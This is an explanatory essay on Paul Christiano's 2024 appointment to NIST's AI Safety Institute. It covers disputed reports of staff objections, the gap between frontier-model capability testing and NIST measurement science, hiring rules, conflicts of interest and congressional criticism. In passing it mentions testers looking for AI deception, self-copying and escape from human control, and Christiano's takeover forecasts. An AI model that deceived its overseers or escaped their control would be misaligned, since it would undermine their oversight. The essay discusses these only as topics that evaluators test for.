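Divyansh Kaushik was the only named person VentureBeat quoted about the appointment. He worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He did not work at NIST and had no inside knowledge of the threats. Both sides have quoted him, usually using only the half of his comments that supports their position.

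Kowatek's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher* (2024) preserves an early version of the article, in which Kaushik sounds like a critic of the appointment. He said that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that a program to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was uncharted territory. "I totally understand the apprehension NIST scientists would be having," he added. If appointments drove out NIST's "superstar scientists", he hoped Raimondo would look at "what she will lose by appointing one person" and reconsider. He wanted the institute to build on NIST's strengths "rather than trying to remake what NIST's mission is".

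Kaushik then complained on X that the article lacked "extremely important context". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the posts in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #55* (2024). Kaushik wrote that the executive order asked NIST and the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. He understood that the job was not political, and objected that VentureBeat hadn't identified the position, which led readers to assume it was a leadership role. He thought that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon". He did not know whether scientists had threatened to quit, but wrote that "obviously that would be serious if true".

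VentureBeat revised the article in line with these complaints. It changed "crucial position" to "crucial, though non-political, position". It also added a paragraph near the top in which Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified", and a passage near the end quoting his post in praise of fast hiring. The revised version also describes NIST's mission and lists "measurement science" and "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies, which helps explain why its scientists might object. VentureBeat did not change its account of the threats or the sourcing for it.

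The one outside expert seemed worried about the hire in the early version and delighted with it in the X posts, but his two sets of comments are compatible. Christiano could be very good at testing AI models, and scientists who had spent their careers on well-defined measurements could still reasonably wonder what his arrival meant for the agency.

Some of Kaushik's context, however, was wrong or too generous. The main questions about weapons had gone to other departments. Christiano's experience in machine learning and in testing what models can do matters a great deal for such work, but he was not an expert on pathogens or nuclear materials. Readers who assumed he would have a leadership role were right, as Raimondo put him on the institute's executive leadership team in April.

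### Who the sources were, and whether anyone left

Readers soon noticed that VentureBeat had not described its sources as NIST employees. Reporters normally give as much detail about an anonymous source as the source will allow, since "a NIST scientist" is more convincing than a person with "direct knowledge of the situation". The sources may have worked elsewhere, perhaps in another part of the Commerce Department or in a policy group that follows it. They may also have worked at NIST and feared being identified, which would be reasonable if only a few people knew about the hire.

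In the same week, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former NIST employees, for its report on the agency's decaying buildings. Their willingness to talk to the press is only weak evidence that VentureBeat's sources came from outside NIST, because complaining about the condition of buildings is much safer than accusing the Commerce Secretary of forcing through an appointment.

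Christiano's supporters mostly didn't believe the story. Mowshowitz quoted a commenter who read it as "two activists complaining out of 3500 employees". Mowshowitz suspected a deliberate smear campaign and thought the article might be an attempt to create the crisis it reported. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, Christiano's former employer, called the opponents "thoughtless and reckless". None of them had evidence about the sources. VentureBeat hadn't identified its sources as activists, and an unknown number of their colleagues may have agreed with them.

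The sources said that Christiano was about to join the institute more than a month before he did, so they must have known something about the hiring, or known someone who did. But they could have known about it without being good judges of the mood among NIST's scientists, and someone who leaks a decision in order to stop it has a reason to exaggerate the opposition.

The December complaint about NIST's grants had much better support than anything in the March report. Six members of Congress signed a letter, a spokesperson gave dates on the record, and NIST responded, although the link to RAND depended on anonymous sources. The March report relied almost entirely on such sources. Some people at NIST probably disliked the appointment, and one or more of them may well have talked about leaving, but nothing published supports the word "revolt".

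There is also no sign that the threats led to resignations. After the April announcement, Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff considering resignation and found none. It noted that the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, so it could not establish whether anyone had left or planned to. The lack of public statements is weak evidence that nobody resigned, because a scientist who resigns in protest may take another job and say nothing, though a large walkout would have been hard to hide.

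Staff numbers wouldn't show whether anyone left NIST in protest at Christiano's appointment. In May 2024 Locascio told the House Science Committee that budget cuts had forced NIST to freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programs, according to Taylor (2024), writing for the American Institute of Physics. An AI scientist who left that spring might have been protesting, or might have taken a better-paid job because of the cuts.

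As of December 2026, no NIST employee has publicly described the objections under their own name, and nobody has publicly tied a resignation to Christiano's hiring. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department has publicly confirmed or denied VentureBeat's account.

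## How frontier model testing differs from NIST's measurement science

The closest thing to a scientific objection in VentureBeat's report was Divyansh Kaushik's remark that evaluating "hypothetical risks" was new to NIST. The difference he pointed to is real and has little to do with effective altruism. In 2024, tests for dangerous AI capabilities met few of the standards that a NIST chemist expects of any number the agency endorses.

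### What NIST expects of a measurement

In *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (2015), the NIST statistician Antonio Possolo defined measurement as comparing something with a standard to estimate the true value of one of its properties, and evaluating the uncertainty of that estimate, in support of a decision. The definition covers computational processes and both physical and "virtual" objects, so it includes language models. Elham Tabassi, later the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, was among the colleagues who gave Possolo feedback.

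The work starts with the measurand, the exact property to be measured. It has to be specific, such as the concentration of sodium in a urine sample rather than just "sodium." NIST certifies that a reference sample for vitamin D tests contains 28.8 nanograms per milliliter of one form of the vitamin, give or take 1.1, with 95 percent probability. Even a definition this narrow can be slightly ambiguous in practice. Some laboratories detect vitamin D with an antibody, and chemists can't always be sure what the antibody has bound to. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty and, when it is large enough to matter, include an estimate of it in the total uncertainty.

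They also need a procedure that others can repeat and an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could make the result wrong and by how much. In one of Possolo's examples, measuring the temperature of a heated bath, the budget has to include two sources of error. Currents in the liquid make the readings vary, which anyone can see by measuring again. A badly calibrated thermometer also shifts every reading by the same unknown amount, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the error.

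Traceability links a measurement result to a reference. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, gives NIST's definition, which requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each adding uncertainty. A factory might check its scale against weights that a laboratory has compared with better weights, and so on back to the kilogram. The reference can also be something other than a unit. For example, geologists can trace a mineral's hardness to a set of ten reference minerals by testing which ones it scratches.

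Counting is the kind of measurement closest to AI testing, because most AI scores are counts of solved tasks. A technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells might report 63, give or take 8. But the technician also needs a standard for what a neutrophil looks like, with enough pictures to cover the normal variety. Without that standard, Possolo and his co-authors write, calling the count traceable to the number one is as trivial as saying that 63 times 1 is 63. Under NIST's policy, traceability alone doesn't make a result fit for its purpose, since the uncertainty may still be too large for the decision at hand.

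### From a threat model to a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model is close to being able to help someone cause severe harm. Google DeepMind, one of the companies that run such tests, describes the usual steps in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and how much damage would follow. They use it to set a capability threshold, for example that the model can help an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that such thresholds can be "fairly abstract", because somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. The threshold is the closest thing the evaluation has to a measurand, the quantity being measured, but there is no agreed way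 to quantify the uncertainty in "meaningfully" the way chemists can quantify it in a vitamin D test.

Evaluators can't ask an amateur to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesize a pathogen. NIST uses proxies too. One of Possolo's examples is estimating how likely a bullet is to go through body armor, which can be tested with no one wearing it. But that test can produce the event people worry about, a bullet going through armor, while a multiple-choice test is far removed from building a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that are safe to run. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. This is a weak requirement, though much better than no check, and evaluators would still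 have to judge whether the results carry over from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

The evaluators then try to bring out the model's best performance, since a determined criminal would do the same. They improve the prompts, give the model tools, or train it further, a step called elicitation. Google DeepMind's researchers cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Further improvement is always possible, and the researchers call the right amount of effort an open question. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores without either making a mistake. Like the miscalibrated thermometer, a weak setup lowers every score, and repeating the test doesn't help.

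AI test scores often come without any statement of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from leading AI conferences. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of the definitions that papers gave for what they were testing, 48 percent were contested. Most of these benchmarks did not concern weapons, so the figures describe AI benchmarking in general.

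AI testing also lacks an accepted equivalent of the vitamin D sample, such as a model with a certified score that laboratories could use to check their own setups. NIST has started on part of this problem. In July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it announced a program to test models on data that developers can't see, using common metrics and scoring. Developers could then compare their results properly, although the scores would be traceable only to NIST's data and not to real-world harm.

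Finally, someone compares the score with the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the test, so that nobody is tempted to change them after seeing the score. Developers also usually set an earlier warning threshold, which gives them time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the real one.

Even with good instruments, it can be hard to tell whether something has crossed a threshold. Possolo describes a driver whose two blood alcohol readings were 0.082 and 0.083, just above a legal limit of 0.08. An uncertainty analysis put the probability that the driver was really over the limit at only 77 percent. But the limit had a clear meaning, and the driver hadn't chosen it. AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds, and they have to judge both whether a model has crossed one and what crossing it would mean.

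### A ten-point difference

Suppose that one model solves 45 of 100 tasks and another solves 35 of a separate 100. The first looks clearly better. Assume that the tasks are independent and that both sets come from the same pool. The usual formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) set out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.069$$

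The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of about 6.9 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −3.5 to +23.5. Because the interval includes zero, the two models may be equally good, or the second may be slightly better. The gap could also be more than 20 points.

Testers can narrow this interval by giving both models the same 100 tasks and comparing the results task by task. If both models solve 30 of the tasks, only the first solves another 15, and only the second solves another 5, the totals are still 45 and 35, but the standard error falls to about 4.4 points and the interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5. Testers could instead use 1,000 separate tasks for each model, and with the same percentages the interval would run from 5.7 to 14.3.

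Bowyer and his co-authors warn that the formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations of a single model on 100 tasks, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model fails every task, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. This is a serious flaw in safety testing, where total failure is the hoped-for result. Bowyer and his co-authors recommend other methods, including a simple Bayesian one. Applied to the model that solved 45 tasks, it gives about an 85 percent chance that the model's true success rate is above 40 percent. A developer who had set the threshold at 40 percent would be in much the same position as the judge in the drunk-driving case.

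All of this assumes that the testers care about a wider pool of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on a larger set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not the second, so a single "accuracy" figure is hard to interpret unless the report specifies which measure it is.

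More tasks don't remove every kind of error either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than another, which matters if the aim is to rank the models themselves. For a benchmark with $n$ tasks and $k$ scaffolds, the researchers calculate the reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

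$$\frac{D}{D + \dfrac{T}{n} + \dfrac{S}{k} + \dfrac{E}{nk}}$$

Here $D$ is the variation from lasting differences between models. The other terms are noise. $T$ comes from models being good at particular tasks, $S$ from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $E$ from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the $T$ and $E$ terms but not the $S$ term. If $S$ is as large as $D$ and the testers use one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks they add.

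In the real data, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.84 on another, and even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, reliability was at least 0.94 on the benchmarks they studied. Testers can therefore compare systems quite dependably on a certain kind of task. Their conclusions about the underlying model are less dependable, but a government needs those conclusions if it wants to know what a criminal could do with the model using different software.

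Even a very narrow interval would not show whether the tasks represent real harm. Two studies from early 2026 show how much this can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with little biology experience answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. On a virology test, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

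*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

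So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. The models tested date from mid-2025 and current ones are much more capable, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do now. The two studies also used different tasks, and their results don't contradict each other. Still, an official who had seen only the computer scores would probably have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory, and adding more questions to the computer test would not have corrected that expectation.

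### What "ideology" could mean here

When a harm has never happened, testers have no accident records to show them what to test for, so they have to rely on their own views about what is likely. Someone who expects AI to escape human control will look for deception and self-copying, while someone who worries about discrimination will test hiring software. Critics of the institute's direction feared that testers' prior beliefs would determine what got measured, and that NIST's name would make those choices look scientific. Rumman Chowdhury had made a similar point about the field in 2023.

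The phrase "hypothetical risks" fits the catastrophe, but whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software is a fact about the model today, and testers can get it right or wrong. By contrast, no capability test could confirm Christiano's percentages for an AI takeover, which he had presented as rough personal guesses.

His supporters replied that Biden's executive order had set the subjects, as NIST's own list of its duties under the order shows. This is a good answer to the worry that Christiano would bring weapons and cyberattacks into an agency that had no role in them. But the order left the threat models, proxy tasks and thresholds largely to officials, and a head of AI safety would have a lot of influence over them. RAND staff had also contributed to the order, so it wasn't wholly independent of the community that critics distrusted.

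People in this dispute used the word "ideology" to make at least three different complaints: that the testers choose biased questions, that they get biased answers, and that they have no proper method. The evidence for each complaint is quite different.

Some bias in choosing what to test is unavoidable, because metrology has no rule for deciding which quantities deserve measuring. On Possolo's definition, a measurement supports a decision, and someone has to choose which decision. This applies equally to people who would rather test for discrimination. Christiano has spent years working on the danger of AI takeover, so he will probably think of takeover first. The remedy is to include people with other concerns, publish the plans, and take comments, which NIST already knew how to do.

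Biased answers would be much more serious, and elicitation leaves room for them. A tester who wants an alarming result can keep improving the setup until one appears, and a company that wants to release a product can stop early. But the available evidence doesn't suggest that Christiano's circle skewed results toward alarm. His organization's tests of GPT-4 had been reassuring. The laboratory trial, which had a METR researcher as one of its two senior authors, found no significant effect on its main outcome. The trial also guarded against bias in ways that work whatever the researchers believe. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used AI, and assessors judged the results without knowing this either.

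NIST also doesn't expect its scientists to have no prior beliefs. Possolo describes measurement uncertainty as a "subjective construct" that expresses how firmly a metrologist believes a result, and accepts that two metrologists with the same reading may report different uncertainties. But they must record that uncertainty, and they are disagreeing about the value of a quantity that both have defined. Testers using a phrase like "meaningfully increases" could disagree about what the quantity is without noticing.

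The complaint about method has the most support, much of it from NIST. The agency's 2023 risk framework acknowledged the lack of agreed measurements. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written later by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that many evaluations never state exactly what they measured, let alone show that they measured it properly. It also lists as an open question how well tests before release predict risks afterwards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST released for comment in 2026, says that consistent testing practices were "only beginning to emerge".

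However, tests for present-day harms have the same problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. A low correlation doesn't prove that either test is bad, since they may define the concept differently. It is harder to explain this way why rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, looked more like rankings on reasoning tests than like those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. NIST would therefore have needed better methods even if it had ignored catastrophic risks and concentrated on discrimination.

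In May 2024, NIST launched ARIA, a program that takes another approach to everyday risks by combining model testing and red-teaming with field tests in which people use the system in realistic conditions. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki said human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about beforehand. Field testing is much easier to do with a chatbot that gives bad advice than with one that might help someone make a weapon.

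Good methods are scarce, so NIST has reason to be careful about what it certifies, but the scarcity is a weak reason to avoid hiring someone who has built the tests. NIST director Laurie Locascio said in the agency's April 2024 announcement that Christiano and the other new leaders would "help establish the measurement science" for safe AI, which suggests that this science didn't exist yet. Christiano could help design the tests, but the institute would still need NIST's statisticians to work out how far to trust the results.

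## The appointment of April 2024 and the objections in Congress

On 16 April 2024, the Commerce Department gave Christiano a mostly technical job. In the announcement, NIST and the department wrote that he would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", concentrating on "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and on the precautions developers should take to make frontier models safer and more secure.

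This description doesn't include alignment research or awarding grants, which critics of the RAND plan might have worried about. Christiano also couldn't stop a company from releasing a model, since NIST isn't a regulator. But he would have a large say in what to test for.

### The rest of the team

Raimondo named four other people on the same day. One was Mara Campbell, a lawyer, who became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. She had managed internal operations for a Commerce Department agency with 300 staff, where she also worked on COVID relief and on programs under the CHIPS and Science Act.

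Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was a social anthropologist who directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California. He had spent more than a decade managing research programs for the defense and intelligence agencies, including work on measuring trust and trustworthiness. His new job was to shape the AI Safety Institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders.

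Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, took leave to become senior adviser and to make sure that civil society groups were heard. His book *Just Giving* (2018) is about how large-scale philanthropy can undermine democracy, which made him an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted a billionaire's foundation to control the institute. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, came from the White House's AI office and had helped with the executive order. He had also worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and advised the United Nations' human rights office.

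The five newcomers joined Kelly and Tabassi, making seven leaders. Christiano was the only one who had built a career in alignment, so it would be unfair to say that Raimondo had handed the institute to one school of thought. The mix of backgrounds was less reassuring to those worried about who would design the tests for dangerous capabilities, because Christiano was the only newcomer with that job. Reich could bring in people who cared about discrimination, and Russell could argue for different priorities, but the announcement gave neither of them the task of choosing test questions or deciding which scores indicated danger.

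Tabassi was the obvious internal check on Christiano, since the job of chief technology officer also covered evaluations of language models. The department didn't say in April which of them would make the final decision on a test. Only Tabassi and Latonero had worked at NIST before, so the list would have done little to change the minds of any laboratory scientists who already thought Washington was imposing the institute on the agency.

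### Critics and supporters

Press reports singled out Christiano among the five new members. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline and opened with his 50 percent forecast, without its caveats. Ars Technica wrote, in a passage that Slashdot quoted, that "some fear" the appointment would encourage unscientific thinking.

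Ars Technica named one critic, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. According to a copy of the article on NewsBlur, Bender blamed Biden's executive order more than Christiano. She said that "weird AI doomer discourse" had got into the order, that NIST "has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios" as a result, and that this led to the appointment. She also thought NIST could probably have taken the work in a different direction.

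The order did cover loss of human control, as Bender said, but it also covered cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which are real threats, and the Commerce Department had given Christiano the national security part of the work. NIST couldn't refuse the tasks the president had assigned, but it had some freedom in how much effort to put into each. Bender's criticism would be better directed at those choices.

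Alignment researchers were pleased by the news but had doubts of their own. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it promising in the comments on *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, but argued that NIST was a bad place for this work. He wrote that NIST's standards are almost always about "extremely objective and very well-established science", while AI safety researchers hadn't yet agreed on their basic concepts. Divyansh Kaushik had said something similar in March when he sympathized with NIST's scientists, though he was worried about the effect on NIST rather than on the safety work.

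Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied that he saw no sign Christiano would do alignment research in the job. Finding out whether a model can do something dangerous is different from making it behave well. Habryka was willing to use another name for the work but thought his point still held, because tests like METR's are also open-ended research. He was right, given how little agreement there was on how to run such tests.

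Another commenter wrote that there had been a strong case for putting a security-focused institute in the Department of Homeland Security or the Energy Department, but the order had given the job to NIST, so people who cared about it should help NIST do it well. This seems the most sensible comment in the thread, and it shows that someone could support Christiano's appointment without thinking that NIST was the natural place for him.

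Commenters in the thread then discussed biosafety levels, the four grades of precautions for laboratories that handle pathogens. AI companies had started to copy the idea, and one commenter thought this was a mistake because the levels are lists of restrictions rather than measurements of risk, and because accidents had kept happening in laboratories that were trying to follow them. David Manheim, who has worked professionally on biological risks, answered that the levels work and that the problems are patchy oversight and too little transparency. If Manheim is right, good written standards for AI would still need someone to enforce them, and NIST has no power to do that.

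### How the government can hire an AI researcher

One of VentureBeat's anonymous sources had complained in March that officials rushed the hire. Whether this was fair depends partly on the hiring rules, which give agencies several ways to bring in an outsider.

| Route | How it works | Public notice of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | The agency rates the applicants against each other and gives preference to veterans | Required |
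| Direct hire | The agency can choose any qualified applicant without rating them or applying veterans' preference | Required |
| Excepted service | The agency appoints someone outside the competitive rules, often for a fixed term | Often not required |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | A university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit lends an employee for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more | Not required |

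Competitive hiring takes about 100 days on average, so Biden's executive order gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 60 days to consider faster routes for AI jobs. At the end of December 2023, the office let agencies use direct hire for several kinds of AI work, including computer science, and approved temporary excepted appointments. By April 2024, agencies had hired 150 people into AI roles, according to White House figures that Senator Ted Cruz later cited.

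Pay was a harder problem, because the top salary on the government's main pay scale in 2024 was $191,900. OpenAI had paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million as early as 2016, according to its tax filing. NIST had some special pay powers but couldn't come close to matching that. Such an agency will tend to attract people who can afford a pay cut and care a great deal about the work. In AI safety, many of those people are worried about catastrophe, and some are effective altruists. This would produce some of the pattern critics noticed in Washington even if nobody had planned it. Christiano came from a nonprofit, so he probably gave up less money than someone leaving a large AI company would have.

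No published source shows which route NIST used for Christiano. The best clue is his NIST staff page, which lists him as "Paul Christiano (Fed)". NIST doesn't define the labels in its staff directory, but "Fed" presumably means a federal employee and "Assoc" an associate from outside. If so, he was probably not on loan from a nonprofit, although the law on loans also lets an agency give a borrowed person a temporary federal appointment. The label doesn't show whether NIST used competitive hiring, direct hire or an excepted appointment.

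The accusation that the appointment was "rushed" is weak. Four months passed between the announcement of the institute and VentureBeat's report, which is long enough for an ordinary federal hire. If NIST did move faster than usual, it was following the president's instructions to agencies. VentureBeat's source did not allege that officials had skipped a required public notice, waived an ethics review or hired someone who couldn't do the job, any of which would have made haste a real fault.

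The complaint that nobody knew about the hire is slightly stronger. Under direct hire, NIST would have had to give public notice of the job, and staff could have seen it. Under an excepted appointment, they might have learned of the hire only when somebody told them. Such an appointment can be legal and still annoy people, especially at an agency where staff are used to publishing drafts and asking for comments.

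### The posts he gave up

Christiano's most important outside post was at Anthropic, whose models the institute would want to test. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five members of a body that can choose some of the company's directors, and a majority of them within four years. Anthropic chose trustees with no financial interest in the company and designed the trust to keep it that way. This reduces the worry about money, but someone who helps choose a company's board can't also test its products for the government.

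Anthropic later stated that Christiano "stepped down in April 2024" from its Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the government job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces the notice, which gives only the month and so doesn't show whether he left before his first day at the institute or shortly after it.

The records for his other positions are less detailed. METR describes Christiano as "no longer affiliated" with it but doesn't say when he left its board. He also appears to have stopped running the Alignment Research Center, though this is inferred from a 2026 post, *Returning to ARC*, which explains why he was going back to lead it. The center now lists him as executive director.

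Resigning from a post removes only part of a conflict of interest. Federal law also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Under ethics rules, officials generally must stay out of matters involving an organization they worked for or served as a trustee within the past year, unless their agency approves. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, well outside that period, but his ties to Anthropic and METR were much more recent and required care in 2024. OpenAI became a more serious problem two years later, when he joined the board of its foundation and recused himself from some of his government work.

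### The July 2024 letter

Cruz, a Texas Republican, mentioned Christiano in a letter to Raimondo dated 1 July 2024. He wrote as the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, the leader of its minority party. The committee's website hosts the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), but the committee, which Democrats controlled, did not vote on it or adopt its claims. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on the letter on 9 July, along with similar letters to the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department.

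Cruz mentioned Christiano only in a footnote. In the main text he wrote that some officials carrying out the executive order were "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry" and might receive confidential data from AI companies. In the footnote he gave Christiano as an example because Christiano used to run a team at OpenAI. He called him "the head of AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Science and Technology", getting both his job and the agency's name wrong. He did not mention Christiano's connection to Anthropic, which was more recent and more awkward.

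The letter was mainly about loans of staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Cruz pointed to the White House's announcement in April that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days while hiring only 150 people for AI work. He asked who had done the rest of the work, and suggested that outside groups had lent staff to the government and paid their salaries. He cited press reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had funded the placement of associates in the White House science office, and that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

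The number of hires is weak evidence because agencies could have given the work to people they already employed, as Cruz acknowledged in the same letter. NIST clearly did some of this, since Tabassi and other staff had worked on AI for years. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. According to Axios, the Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the government lacked complete data on these loans and did not know how often agencies used them. The auditors also saw advantages in the program, such as the flexibility it gives agencies.

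The White House had earlier borrowed Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown research center that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered the cost, but Buchanan still had a job to return to at the center. Buchanan said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

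In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz's staff went further than the letter, writing that the administration might be using the program to "temporarily hire Big Tech AI employees". For-profit companies can't lend staff under this law, so a technology company or its founder would have to act through a university or nonprofit. That can happen, as with Schmidt and Moskovitz, but funding a nonprofit is different from sending one's own employees into government.

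Cruz's requests to Raimondo were more careful than his accusations. He asked for the names of everyone working at Commerce through a loan or a similar program, and for the title, office and duties of each person hired for AI work since October 2023. The requests were reasonable because the department had asked Congress for 33 more AI positions at NIST without disclosing how many AI staff it already had. A full answer would probably have shown whether Christiano was on loan. Cruz set a deadline of 15 July. Neither his September letter to RAND nor the Washington Examiner's article cites a reply from Commerce.

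### Capture and ideology

Cruz combined two accusations that need different evidence. One is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to oversee them. The other is that those officials hold an ideology that distorts their work. A captured official would favor the big companies, through lenient treatment or by hindering their smaller rivals, while an ideological one might antagonize every company equally.

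He set out the capture theory most fully at a committee session in late July, in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products and ask the government to save them from themselves. He said they place former employees in government to write the rules, then applaud the result because expensive rules keep out competitors.

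Parts of Cruz's theory did happen. Some AI companies had warned about their own technology, and former employees had taken government jobs. The companies' support for the institute was also easy to find. On 29 July the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced a letter from 50 groups asking Congress to give the institute a basis in law. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, helped organize it. Supporters saw the letter as proof that the institute had broad backing, but someone who already accepted Cruz's theory would see the companies' support as confirming it.

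The theory fits Christiano poorly. Cruz's only evidence about him was a job Christiano had left three years earlier, and Cruz didn't cite any decision that had favored OpenAI. Biden's reporting rules covered only very large models, so they applied to the companies that supposedly benefited and exempted nearly all their smaller rivals. Cruz could reply that the government might lower the threshold later, or that the cost of complying would deter a start-up from growing. Those are real concerns about the rules, but Christiano hadn't written them and had no power to change them.

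A milder version of the concern applies to Christiano. An official who tests a company's models learns its secrets, needs its cooperation and may have friends there. The institute could not avoid this problem by choosing someone else, because nearly everyone who knew how to test frontier models in 2024 had worked either for one of the companies or with their permission. It could limit the problem through recusals, rules on confidential data and published test methods.

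Cruz's ideological objections changed during the summer. In July he called Moskovitz a leader of the effective altruism movement and described the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical". His September letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, was mainly about censorship. In it he argued that the people behind the executive order had earlier helped the administration suppress speech on social media, and he referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". His evidence included two Homeland Security contracts under which RAND studied misinformation.

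Those contracts are evidence about RAND's work but not about Christiano's, which was to test models for dangers to national security. Cruz had stronger grounds for objecting to NIST's wider AI program, because its risk framework treats harmful bias as a problem and the order also gave NIST work on labelling AI-made content. But his objection conflicts with the view of Bender, who wanted the government to pay more attention to bias and less to catastrophe, so NIST could not have satisfied both of them by replacing Christiano.

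Cruz also told Matheny, "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's trust. But Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, according to the Anthropic notice that also records Christiano's departure. Cruz may have relied on Anthropic's original list of trustees, which his letter cites.

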